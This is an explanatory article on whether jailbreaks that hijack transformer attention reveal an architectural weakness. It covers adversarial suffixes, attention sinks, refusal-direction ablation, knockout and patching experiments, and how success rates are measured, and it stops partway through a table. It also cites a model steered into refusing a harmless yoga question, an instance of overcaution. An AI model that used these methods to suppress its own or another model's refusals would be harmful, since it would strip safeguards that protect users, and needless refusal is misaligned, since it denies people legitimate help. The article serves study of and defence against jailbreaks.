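# Do attention-based attacks show a structural weakness in transformers?

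## How does attention work, and what are sinks and refusals?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by repeatedly applying attention, a step in which each position collects information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and the design has since become the standard basis of large language models.

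Attention determines what information reaches each position in a transformer, so text that captures much of it can crowd out the rest of the input. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced one family of attacks on safety-trained chat models to roughly this effect. Researchers disagree about whether such attacks expose a fault in the transformer itself or only in how developers have trained particular transformers.

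### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 tokens in the English-German system of Vaswani and colleagues). It then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list had 512 numbers in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information across positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

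Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, the vector at a position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Information that one layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

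The feed-forward part handles one position at a time, so information can move between positions only through attention. A chat model computes the first word of its reply at the last position of the prompt. The user's request sits at earlier positions, so it can influence that word only through attention.

### Queries, keys and values

Attention starts by multiplying each position's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much position *i* takes from position *j*, the model multiplies the query of *i* with the key of *j* entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The result is a score. A function called softmax turns a position's scores into attention weights, by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total,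 so that the weights are all positive and sum to one. The output for position *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d to keep them from growing with d, the number of entries in each query and key. If those entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of their products has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. Very large scores push softmax into a region where it barely responds to small changes, and the researchers suspected that this slows learning.

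Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with d = 64. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Suppose one position in one head can attend to four tokens, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 after division by √d. A fifth token is then added with a score of 4.

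| Token | Score | Weight among four tokens | Weight among five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Second | 1 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fifth | 4 | – | 0.82 |

Nothing about the first token has changed. Its score is still 2, and it still outweighs the second by a factor of e. But the weights have to sum to one, the fifth token takes about 0.82 of the total, and every other token keeps only 18 per cent of the weight it had. Attention is a fixed budget, and because of the exponential a lead of two points in the score is a lead of more than seven to one in the weight. (How large a lead an input can gain in a real model is a separate, mathematical question.)

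### Why a weight is not an effect

A token's influence on the output depends on both its attention weight and the size of its value vector, because the weight multiplies that vector. The fifth token's weight of 0.82 is therefore not enough to determine its influence. If the first four tokens have value vectors of length 1 and the fifth has one of length 0.05, the fifth token contributes a vector of length 0.04 to the output, while the first, with a weight of only 0.11, contributes one of length 0.11.

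The fifth token still affects the output in this example because it shrinks the contributions of the other four to less than a fifth of what they were. A heavily weighted token can therefore act on the output by adding its own content or by reducing what other tokens contribute, and the attention weight alone is not enough to tell which. Elhage and colleagues describe the two separable operations behind this. The query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes and passes on.

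Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that the gap is large in practice. They ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and measured both the attention weights and the length of each weighted value vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it. BERT gave high weights to punctuation and to the special markers that separate passages, but the weighted vectors for those tokens were short, so the tokens contributed little. For the separator markers, higher weights tended to go with vectors that were shorter before weighting (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. This fits an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues (2019), cited in the paper, that changing the size of the weights on the separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

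The length of a token's contribution is a better guide to its influence than its attention weight, but neither accounts for what happens after that attention computation. Later layers may amplify a small contribution or leave a large one unused.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separators are an early case of what researchers now call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that draws an extremely large share of attention but carries very little relevant content. In language models that write from left to right, the typical sink is the first token of the text, whatever it is. In LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, and in other widely used models, the first token receives more attention than any other token in 98 per cent of heads.

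The survey gives a threshold for the attention half of the definition. A token counts as a sink if the sum of the weights it receives from all positions in the text exceeds τ times the average sum over all tokens, where τ is a large number such as 1,000. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used texts of 64 tokens and counted a head as having a sink if the first token received an average weight above 0.3 across positions.

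The thresholds in these two tests differ much more than they appear to. Each position distributes one unit of attention, so the average token receives one unit, and no token can receive more units than the text has positions. With τ at 1,000, no token in a text of a thousand tokens or fewer can qualify. The cut-off used by Gu and colleagues is about 19 times the average, and they say they know of no principled way to choose it. A statement such as "99 per cent of heads have a sink" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

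By their own test, they found a sink at the first token in 99 per cent of the heads of LLaMA3-8B and 77 per cent of those of GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model. Sinks depend little on the meaning of the text, since the figure for LLaMA3-8B was still 91 per cent when they fed it random tokens. The first token's value vectors were also far shorter than those of other tokens, much as in the example above. A common explanation is that the attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, so the head has to put the surplus on some token. One token often receives most of the attention in a normally working model, so this pattern is not by itself a sign of an attack.

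### Refusals and the refusal direction

Developers train a language model to predict text and then train it further, or fine-tune it, to follow instructions. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how refusal is represented in the residual stream. They gave a model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded its internal vectors, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a vector that points from a typical harmless request towards a typical harmful one. They computed one such vector for each layer and for each of several token positions. The one that controlled refusal best in a validation test is the refusal direction. An experimenter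 can change how far a vector extends along this direction, which is a single number, without changing the rest of the vector.

The researchers tested this direction in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along the direction everywhere in the model (x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx, where x is an activation vector and r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1) largely stopped the models from refusing a standard set of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

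These recordings come from the formatting tokens that close the user's turn and stand between the request and the reply. Those tokens are the same in every conversation, so the tokens themselves carry no information about the request. Any difference between harmful and harmless requests at those positions must have arrived through attention, and anything that disturbs that transfer could weaken the refusal.

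Later work has complicated Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction mediates refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, cites two further findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. These findings don't invalidate the results of Arditi and colleagues' interventions, but they suggest that the refusal direction is a useful gauge of refusal and not the whole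 mechanism.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. One much-studied form is the adversarial suffix, which is machine-optimised, usually unreadable text that an attacker adds after the request. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak method by its attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that a specified judge counts as successful.

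An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge, the method used to decide whether each reply counts as a success. The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A reply that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other reply, including gibberish, counts as a success for the attack. Because gibberish was being counted this way, Arditi and colleagues added a second judge, a language model that Meta had fine-tuned to detect harmful content, and reported both scores. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a classifier that grades each reply from 0 to 1. They counted grades of 0.65 and above as successes, grades of 0.35 and below as failures, and the rest as borderline. If 40 of 100 replies are successes and 30 are borderline, the success rate is 40 per cent when borderline replies count as failures and 70 per cent when they count as successes.

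Test conditions can change the success rate just as much. When Arditi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in Llama-2 7B, the success rate was 22.6 per cent with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9 per cent without it, as scored by the same judge. Differences between the success rates in two papers may therefore be due only to different test conditions.

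### Attention knockout and activation patching

A suffix can take up much of the attention during a successful jailbreak without that attention being the cause. To test for causation, researchers change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), blocks attention between chosen positions and measures how much the prediction worsens. Experimenters commonly set the blocked scores to minus infinity. The weights must still sum to one, so the remaining tokens take up the blocked tokens' weight. Knocking out the fifth token in the table, for example, would raise the first token's weight from 0.11 back to 0.61. Because a knockout also changes these other weights, it needs controls. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a model links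 answer options to their names and descriptions, blocks other connections in the same layers as controls.

Unlike knockout, activation patching copies information instead of blocking it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives lay readers an example in which values saved from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" are copied into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the copied values were enough to produce the change. If it stays at Rome, the relevant information was elsewhere in the model.

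## What does it mean to call the weakness structural?

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes its results in the abstract as exposing "a fundamental structural vulnerability in transformer attention mechanisms". The researchers found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks, and that strengthening those sinks raises the attack's success rate while weakening them lowers it. They traced the effect to sink tokens disturbing the model's internal vectors along the refusal direction. These disturbances add up from layer to layer until they suppress the refusal signal. The results held for several models and several suffix-based methods.

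The abstract bases this conclusion on interventions inside trained models and on results that recur across models and attack methods. Neither kind of evidence compares attention with an alternative. Every model in such tests is a transformer trained first to predict text and then to refuse harmful requests. The same findings could therefore come from a flaw in the attention formula, a pattern learned from predicting text, or a gap in safety training. The abstract does not define "structural", which could refer to any of the three.

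### One word, several claims

In their survey of attention sinks, Su and colleagues also use the phrase "structural vulnerability", for the rule that attention weights must sum to one, which is the usual explanation for sinks. Their account doesn't involve an attacker. The rule holds for every softmax transformer by definition, but a jailbreak also requires the attacker's tokens to become the sink in heads that matter for refusal, with an effect large enough to change the reply. Whether that happens depends on the weights the model has learned.

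Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, blamed a different part of the computation. They studied transformers that process images, and their subtitle calls dot-product attention (scoring tokens by multiplying queries with keys) "harmful" for robustness. They describe how a single key can come to match most queries at once, so that one small region of the image captures the attention of all the others. They also worked out that this is easy when the query and key matrices are large in magnitude, the vectors have many entries, and the inputs to attention are far from zero on average. A designer chooses the number of entries, but training determines the magnitude of the matrices, which they found was far larger in trained models than in randomly initialised ones. The weakness they attribute to the formula therefore also depends on training.

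A third usage comes from work on object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) report that detection collapses under four ways of disrupting a model's attention, and conclude that the weakness lies "in the attention structure itself". "Structure" here seems to mean the pattern of which positions draw on which others, and the experiment shows that a working detector depends on that pattern. But scrambling any component a model depends on will usually make the model fail.

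*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) describes a loss of attention to the harmful request as "a universal phenomenon" of jailbreaks. This is a claim about how common the pattern is, and a pattern can accompany every known jailbreak without the architecture being at fault.

Two years before the ICML paper, Arditi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from similar evidence in their work on the refusal direction. They also found that adversarial suffixes keep the refusal signal from spreading through the model, but they took their findings as a sign that current safety fine-tuning is brittle, which attributes the weakness to training. The two papers differ more on what would have to change to prevent this than on what happens inside the model.

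### Four readings

A weakness is architectural if it follows from the attention computation under every setting of the weights that lets the model do its job. The definition is limited to working models because a useless one can avoid the weakness. If a model's query matrices contained only zeros, every score would be zero, each of n tokens would receive a weight of 1/n, and no added token could capture more than its equal share, but the model could not pick out relevant words either. If the weakness is architectural, no choice of data or training method will remove it from a capable softmax transformer, although a different attention formula might. A single capable softmax transformer that withstood attacks designed with full knowledge of it would refute the claim. This is hard to establish, because the failure of known attacks does not rule out an unknown one.

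A default-training weakness is one that ordinary training produces in nearly all standard transformers, although the attention computation does not force it. The weakness should be slight or absent in a randomly initialised model and grow during training, and it should be possible to train a capable transformer without it. Sinks fit the predictions about ordinary training. Gu and colleagues found them even in small language models and observed that they emerge during pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A proof that every capable softmax transformer has the weakness would refute the default-training reading, because the weakness would then be architectural. Wide variation in the weakness among ordinarily trained models would also refute it.

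If the weakness is recipe-specific, it appears or disappears with the data, safety training or fine-tuning that a developer uses. Two models with the same architecture and pre-training could then differ greatly in how easily they can be jailbroken, and some other recipe would produce refusals that hold. That claim is wrong if vulnerability stays much the same across a wide range of recipes, including some designed to remove it. It is also stronger than the claim that every jailbreak depends on the recipe, which is trivially true because a model that has never learned to refuse has no refusals to defeat.

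A weakness is general if models without attention share it. The natural comparisons are state-space models, such as Mamba, which store information about earlier input in a fixed-size state, and convolutional networks, which process images by combining neighbouring pixels. A general weakness should make these models fail about as often as transformers of similar ability and training. If they fail much less often, even under attacks built for them, the weakness is not general.

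The last condition matters because attacks made for one architecture often fail on another. Jayasundara and colleagues cite a finding that altered images transfer readily between detection transformers but work far less well on convolutional detectors. The first attacks on object detectors targeted convolutional ones and succeeded, so this finding doesn't establish that convolutional detectors are safer. When a borrowed attack works poorly, it shows that the attack was specific to its original target, and the two architectures could both still be weak.

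Different readings can also be true of different parts of the same attack. Language models in general may be vulnerable to added text that stops them from refusing, while the attack's use of attention sinks is possible only in models that have attention. A developer who blocked that use would then have removed one method of attack but left the broader vulnerability in place.

The right fix depends on which reading is correct. If the weakness is architectural, developers need a different attention formula. If it comes from default training, they can keep the formula and change pre-training. If it is recipe-specific, better safety training may be enough. A general weakness would survive a change of architecture, so safeguards outside the model would matter more.

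### What each test can separate

Researchers have six main ways of gathering evidence, and most of them can separate only some of the readings.

| Test | Readings it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene inside one trained model | None of the four | Whether other models, or the same model trained differently, would behave alike |
| Vary the training and keep the architecture fixed | Recipe-specific from the other three; also default-training from architectural, if the change includes pre-training | Whether an untried recipe would succeed where the tested ones failed |
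| Vary the attention formula and keep the data fixed | Readings that tie the weakness to attention from those that do not | Whether the formula forces the weakness or only makes ordinary training likely to produce it |
| Test attention-free models | General from the other three | Whether differences in size, data or safety training explain the result |
| Prove a theorem | Architectural from default-training | Whether real models and real attacks meet the theorem's assumptions |
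| Mount an adaptive attack after a repair | None alone, but it checks whether a repair to training or attention is real | Whether a better attack would still succeed |

Interventions are the best evidence about how an attack works in a given model, but they don't separate the different readings of "structural". For example, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components: a learned bias in the queries, the first layer's processing of position information, and a pattern in the key matrix. Interventions on the model confirmed this account. Yet architectures that lack any one of these components still form sinks. The circuit therefore explains the sink in GPT-2 but not why transformers in general have sinks, and interventions on GPT-2 alone could not have revealed that limit.

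Repeating an intervention in several models gives some evidence of a structural weakness, but less than it seems to, because the models usually have more in common than attention. Developers train them on overlapping data and teach them to refuse in similar ways. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2026) attribute the fact that a jailbreak for one model often works on another to similarity in how the models represent their inputs. To test this, they made models more similar through distillation, training one model on another's outputs and using only harmless material. Jailbreaks then transferred more often. Distillation changed what a model had learned but left the attention formula the same, so the formula cannot explain the increase. The ICML paper claims that a mechanism recurs across models, which is different from one text working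 on several models, but similar training could produce that recurrence too.

There is evidence that can support an architectural explanation of the sinks themselves, as opposed to the attacks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model must respond to a trigger token. It proves that any softmax model that does this task well must concentrate its attention on a sink at every position other than the trigger. The researchers also trained a small softmax model and another that differed only in using ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one. On 1,000 test examples, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. The ReLU model performed comparably but put almost no attention on that token.

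The theorem is the kind of result an architectural claim needs because it covers every softmax model that performs the task. The experiment shows that the task alone does not produce the sink. But neither result involves an attacker. A model could have a sink on its first token for the reason the theorem gives and still refuse every harmful request, so the claim that softmax also forces jailbreaks needs separate evidence.

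The table includes adaptive attacks because a repair can look successful when it has only broken the existing attacks. Deformable attention, which some newer object detectors use, lets each position read from a few chosen locations instead of the whole image. Earlier attacks relied on a single token capturing the attention of every position, which this design prevents. Other researchers soon found attacks suited to the new design, according to Jayasundara and colleagues, whose own method also works on it. Someone who had tested deformable attention only against the older attacks would have wrongly concluded that changing the formula had solved the problem.

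### Why blocking all attention proves little

Attention knockout can stop a jailbreak by blocking attention to the added text. If the block is complete, this result is not evidence that attention is the weak point. A transformer passes information between tokens only through attention, so the jailbreak had to fail once the added text was cut off.

Suppose an experimenter stops every position outside the added text from attending to it, in all heads and all layers. Before the first layer, the vector at each of those positions depends only on its own token and place in the sequence. The first attention step mixes in vectors from other positions, but none from the added text. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. The content of the added text therefore does not affect the vectors at these positions when they enter the second layer, and the same argument applies to every later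 layer.

The model computes its reply as though the added text were blank. The text still takes up space, which can shift the position numbers of later tokens and may have a small effect. If the model refuses the request without the added text, it will almost certainly refuse this one too.

The same block would also cancel a harmless addition, such as an instruction to answer in French, and blocking attention to the request itself would prevent the model from answering it. This isn't specific to transformers, since an experimenter could also make the attack fail in a state-space model by stopping the added tokens from updating the state. A total knockout would stop the attack under all four readings, so its success is not evidence for any of them.

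The architecture also forces part of what researchers observe in suffix attacks. Since no position can attend to later tokens, the internal vectors at the request's tokens are identical with or without a suffix, as Arditi pointed out in an online discussion. A suffix therefore cannot erase the model's reading of the request. It can affect only its own positions and later ones, which hold the reply and the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. An experiment that finds the attack acting on those later positions shows little beyond this constraint on attention.

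Researchers can learn more from partial interventions, because the architecture doesn't determine their outcome. A suffix could affect the reply through the final formatting tokens before it, or the reply's tokens could attend to the suffix directly. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the critical path for the suffixes they studied runs from the suffix to those formatting tokens, which gives anyone designing a defence a specific place to intervene.

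*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin et al., 2026) found that attacks suppress particular attention heads, concentrated in early layers, while other heads keep their safety signal. Every head computes its weights with the same formula, so the difference has to come from what the heads have learned and where they sit in the network. This is evidence against the simplest architectural claim, that attention itself fails under attack. It is still compatible with a weaker claim, that every capable model must have some vulnerable heads.

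Instead of blocking attention, an experimenter can also scale it up or down and measure how the attack's success rate changes. As the contribution of the added text shrinks towards zero, the result approaches that of a total knockout, so some fall in success is to be expected. The effect of scaling up is harder to predict, because a larger contribution might make the attack succeed more often, make no difference or turn the reply into gibberish. In the ICML paper's experiments, the rise in success after amplifying the sinks is therefore better evidence of a mechanism than the fall after weakening them.

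The transformer's architecture also allows an attack to succeed without getting most of the attention. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports successful jailbreaks in which the request kept the larger share of attention at most layers because the added tokens came before it instead of after it. In these cases, the early layers gave more attention to the added tokens and the later layers gave less. Measuring only the later layers would have missed this. The paper concludes that the link between attention and attack success depends on where the added text is placed.

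How much any of these results shows depends on the controls. Suppose that blocking 5 per cent of a model's attention connections cuts an attack's success rate from 60 to 10 per cent. If blocking the same number of randomly chosen connections cuts it to 15 per cent, the experimenter has mostly just damaged the model. If the random block leaves it at 58 per cent, the attack depends on the particular connections chosen. A second control is to replace the suffix with harmless text that draws as much attention. If the model still refuses harmful requests, a large share of attention is not enough to cause a jailbreak, and the content of the suffix must contribute. The experimenter must also check that the altered model still answers ordinary questions, since a model that can't answer anything would be scored as perfectly safe.

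Even a well-controlled intervention shows only how an attack moves through an existing model. To show that attention is unusually weak, researchers would have to compare it with another way of moving information between positions. They would train two models that differ only in that mechanism, using the same data and safety training and reaching similar ability. Attackers with full knowledge of each model and equal computing power would then try to break both.

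## Does changing attention change whether an attack succeeds?

In several cases, changing attention inside a language model during an attack changed whether the attack succeeded. Findings are less consistent on how the attention an attack gains helps it succeed. The fullest evidence concerns adversarial suffixes, which appear to have most of their effect at a few positions just before the reply.

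### The path from the suffix to the reply

Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma2-2B, a small open chat model from Google. They collected 1,200 suffixes from 300 runs of GCG, a widely used optimisation method, including some from intermediate steps. Pairing these with 741 harmful instructions gives about 889,000 possible combinations. Some suffixes worked on many instructions that were not used to optimise them, while others worked on few. The researchers call a suffix's ability to work across instructions its universality.

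Ben-Tov and colleagues located the critical path by knocking out attention one path at a time. It ran from the suffix to the formatting tokens before the reply, not directly to the reply's own tokens.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because the model computes the first word of its reply at the last of those formatting tokens. If none of them can attend to the suffix, a model that opens its refusals with "I cannot" will almost certainly open this reply the same way, and will usually go on to refuse. The finding that the direct path was not critical is more informative, because the model can attend to the suffix throughout the reply, and the attack could have depended on it doing so at every word. The suffix seems to have most of its effect before the model writes anything.

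The second test was activation patching on 300 matched pairs of successful and failed attempts. It pointed to the same path.

Neither test separates the effect of how much attention the suffix receives from the effect of its value vectors. The suffix might affect the formatting tokens because it receives high attention weights, because its value vectors are long, or because those vectors point away from refusal.

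### How much of the output the suffix supplies

To measure weight and content together, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score. The output of attention at one position is a sum of contributions from the tokens it can attend to. If c is the part that comes from the suffix and t is the total, the suffix's dominance is

dominance = (c · t) / (t · t)

where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

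Suppose the suffix adds (3, 1) and the request adds (1, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix's score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0)/16 = 0.75, and the request's is (1 × 4 − 1 × 0)/16 = 0.25. The second entries cancel, so they don't affect either score. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors (3.16 and 1.41) would give the suffix a share of 0.69, but those lengths include the second entries, which don't reach the output.

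The contributions' scores add up to one, but a single score can be negative or greater than one. If the suffix adds (5, 1) and the request adds (−1, −1), the total is again (4, 0), and the scores are 1.25 and −0.25. The request's score is negative because it partly cancels the final output, and the suffix's score is above one because it makes up for what the request cancels.

A token's dominance can also differ sharply from its attention weight. Suppose a sink token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of (0.1, 0), while a request token has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of (4, 0). They contribute (0.09, 0) and (0.4, 0), so the sink's dominance is only 0.18.

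The researchers compared six kinds of suffix and found that GCG suffixes were unusually dominant over the formatting tokens that follow them. They made the comparison because any text just before those tokens might dominate them, whatever it contains, and a high score for a jailbreak suffix would then mean little.

More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal. The rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B and 0.62 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no consistent relation between them. Based on the squares of these correlations, dominance accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in the universality ranking in Gemma and 38 per cent in Qwen. That is a lot for a single internal measurement, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

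The 1,200 suffixes are also not fully independent, because each run contributed four on average, and suffixes from the same run probably resemble one another. An early suffix may score low on both dominance and universality, and a late one high on both, simply because the optimisation has progressed. This could explain some of the correlation even if dominance doesn't make a suffix universal. Using only the final suffix from each run would be a cleaner test. The researchers also built a defence on the finding, which gives some further support for a causal link.

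### Strengthening and weakening the sinks

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* provides more direct evidence because its experiments changed the influence of the suffix's sink tokens. Amplifying that influence raised attack success by as much as 276 per cent, and attenuating it lowered success by as much as 84 per cent. These must be relative changes, since a success rate cannot rise by 276 percentage points. Their practical size therefore depends on how often the attack succeeded before the intervention.

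| Success rate before | After a rise of 276 per cent | After a fall of 84 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 94% | 4% |
| 50% | impossible | 8% |

A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the attack with the largest rise must have started at 26.6 per cent or less. If it started at 25 per cent, amplifying the sinks made an unreliable attack work nearly every time. If it started at 2 per cent, the same proportional rise would mean five or six more successes per hundred requests.

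The two figures are also maxima across several models and attack methods. The largest of many noisy comparisons usually overstates the typical effect, and it doesn't show how much the other combinations of model and attack changed. The results show that suffix sinks can affect success, but estimating the average effect requires the base rates and the full set of comparisons.

The researchers propose small disturbances along the refusal direction as the mechanism. These can add up to a large effect. For example, if the internal vector at the last formatting token would normally extend 10 units along the refusal direction by the middle of the model, and the sinks subtract 0.5 units in each of 16 layers, only 2 units remain.

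A sink could weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request or by adding its own content. Suppose a request token carries 4 units of refusal signal and has an attention weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2 units. If a suffix token draws attention until the request token's weight is only 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.4, even if the suffix token carries no refusal signal. If the suffix token also carries −2 units and has a weight of 0.8, it subtracts another 1.6, leaving a total of −1.2.

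In the proposed mechanism, the sinks themselves disturb the vector along the refusal direction. This is closer to adding content, so it fits poorly with the usual definition of a sink as a token that carries little relevant content. Ben-Tov and colleagues' results also fit poorly with that definition, because their suffixes had high dominance scores and a nearly empty sink would have a low one. The suffix tokens may draw about as much attention as ordinary sinks but contribute more.

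*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) provides separate evidence for the link to refusal. It measured how closely a model's internal vectors aligned with the refusal direction. On average, adding the three least successful suffixes to harmful requests reduced this alignment only slightly, while adding the three most successful ones reduced it substantially. But suffixes were also more likely to transfer if they shifted the internal vectors at right angles to the refusal direction. Such shifts don't change the refusal component, so suppressing that component is probably not the only way these suffixes work.

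Sinks also play a causal role in a different failure, in which language models can malfunction when they meet a long run of one repeated token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the circuit that produces the normal sink on the first token and shows that long repetitions disrupt it. The suffix attacks, by contrast, add new sinks. The researchers report that a targeted patch fixed the failure without harming the model's overall performance, so a weakness can depend on sinks and still be repairable without replacing the transformer.

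### When attention slips away from the request

Hu and colleagues measured how much attention the request loses. Their attention rate is the attention the request receives during an attack divided by the attention it receives without any added text. If the request's share falls from 0.5 to 0.15, for example, the rate is 0.3. They calculated this rate for every head in every layer, at the position where the model produces the first word of its reply.

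They ran GCG on 100 harmful requests in each of four open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attention rate fell in all four as the attack progressed. In Gemma2-9B, the median fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length cannot explain this fall. That length may explain why the rate started below 1, since any added text takes some attention.

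Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with two other kinds of jailbreak, one of which places all its added text before the request. They replaced varying proportions of the added text with meaningless filler. When more of the original text remained, the attack succeeded more often and the request received less attention.

These experiments changed the text and observed attention, so they don't show that the loss of attention caused the jailbreaks. An optimised suffix may weaken refusal in one way and draw attention in another, and both effects would grow as the attack improved. The median also weights every head equally, although many may have nothing to do with refusal. A stronger test would restore the lost attention while leaving the attacking input unchanged.

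*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) reports that restoring attention to the system prompt in Qwen-VL, a model that processes both images and text, cut an attack's success rate from 88 to 26 per cent.

### When the added text comes first

An attack can succeed even when the model pays more attention to the request than to the added text. In the successful attacks in *Beyond Suffixes*, the request kept the larger share of attention at most layers, and these successes were not rare. On Llama-2 7B, an older chat model from Meta, the attack succeeded for 35 of 100 harmful requests when the added text came first and 40 when it came last. Across the five models tested, neither position was consistently better for the attacker.

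This finding and Hu and colleagues' claim that attention slipping is universal can both be true of the same attack, because the two studies measured different things. One of Hu and colleagues' attacks also put its text first. If the request's share of attention falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its attention rate is 0.67, so attention has slipped, but the request still receives more attention than everything else combined.

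Text placed before the request, unlike a suffix, can also change the internal vectors at the request's tokens. Those vectors may then carry information from the added text, which may reach the reply's tokens when they attend to the request. Direct attention to the added text would stay low even though the text had changed how the model interpreted the request.

The measurements in *Beyond Suffixes* would miss this indirect influence because they record attention from the reply's tokens. They also average the attention weights over the tokens in each part of the prompt, so a long stretch of added text could receive more attention in total but less per token. The researchers suggest combining attention with other measurements, such as the refusal direction. A knockout could also show that the indirect route matters more, if blocking attention from the request to the added text stopped the attack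 but blocking attention from the reply to the added text did not.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' localisation cannot be applied to text placed before the request. Their knockout results are for suffixes, which come after the request and so cannot influence the output through the request's tokens.

### Heads that attacks suppress and heads they leave active

Attacks may also affect some heads much more than others, and averaging over the whole model would hide this. Yin and colleagues examined individual heads in two Meta models, Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B. They found the refusal direction in the middle layers, then traced it back through the value and output matrices of earlier heads to estimate how much each head's output contributes to refusal.

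The researchers compared the heads' activity on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbreak versions of those harmful requests that succeeded. Successful attacks were scarce, and from about 10,000 attack samples they kept 176 matched pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. They counted a head as responding differently to two kinds of input if its distributions of activity for them shared less than half of their probability mass.

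Two small groups of attention heads changed in opposite ways under attack. The first group, which the researchers call adversarially compromised heads, are active on ordinary harmful requests but become less active when an attack succeeds. The researchers found 21 among the 416 heads they examined in Llama-3 and 20 among 480 in Llama-2, with more than 60 per cent in the first four layers. The second group, which they call safety-aligned heads, became more active under attack. Llama-3 had 17 and Llama-2 had 19, mostly in the middle layers.

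Yin and colleagues tested whether suppressing the compromised heads could cause a jailbreak. They started with harmful requests that contained no attack and that the models almost always refused. They then subtracted part of the refusal signal from the heads' outputs.

| Heads changed | Harmful requests answered, Llama-3 8B | Harmful requests answered, Llama-2 7B |
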